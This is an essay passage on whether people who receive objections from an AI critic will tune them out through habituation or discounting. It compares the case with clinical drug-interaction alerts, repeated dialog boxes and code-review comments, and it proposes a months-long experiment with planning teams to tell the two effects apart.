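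Requiring a reply to a warning is meant to stop people from dismissing it without thinking. Many prescribing systems ask doctors for a reason when they override an alert, and the answers are often stock phrases. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts. The most common reason was "will monitor as recommended", at 33%. Some of these doctors surely did monitor their patients, but the phrase is not evidence that they did.

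The programmers' voluntary replies were often much more informative. One developer answered that the check the AI tool wanted was already there, four lines above, which anyone could verify. A principal's reply would be similarly useful if he had to name the fact or assumption that the objection got wrong, though he would have time to do this for only a few objections. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that severity tiers and required justifications have proved feasible at single hospitals, but this doesn't show that they improve decisions in general.

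### From alerts to arguments

A prescribing alert is a fixed message about a routine act, and a doctor may see the same one many times. An argued objection to a war or a merger should differ each time, and the principal has more reason to read it carefully. He should therefore be less prone to habituation, but it could still occur if the objections arrive in a familiar format. Vance and colleagues cite an experiment in which people repeatedly saw the same dialogue box before its text changed, and only 14% noticed the change immediately. A principal who gets a page headed "AI red-team comments" with every proposal might miss the one that contains something new. People can also become predictable without repeating themselves word for word, as George Ball did when he became Johnson's domesticated dissenter on Vietnam.

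Discounting applies to arguments more directly, because it depends on how often the adviser is right. But a principal may find that harder to judge than a nurse does. A nurse can check an alarm within minutes, whereas a government makes few strategic decisions and may wait years to find out whether an objection to one was correct. The principal can more easily check small points, such as a wrong date or an irrelevant precedent, and may then distrust the adviser's serious objections because it made mistakes in trivial ones.

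Code review is the closest of these cases to advising, since its comments address a particular piece of work and usually give reasons. Cynthia and colleagues found that developers were most likely to resolve a comment if it included a ready-made code change, and less likely if it was long and complicated. This supports giving the principal an alternative along with the objection, as dialectical inquiry does. However, changing course is easier for a programmer, who can accept a suggested change with a click and undo it the next day, than for a president, who may lose allies and votes by abandoning a policy.

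Cynthia's resolution rates combine comments from the whole period, so they can't show whether a developer heeds fewer comments after months of use. Researchers could test this on planning teams by giving some an AI critic that objects often and others a more selective one for several months, and planting known flaws in practice plans. If discounting is the main problem, attention to correct objections should decline mostly in the teams whose critic objects often. Habituation would reduce attention in both groups, and attention should partly recover after a break or a change of format.
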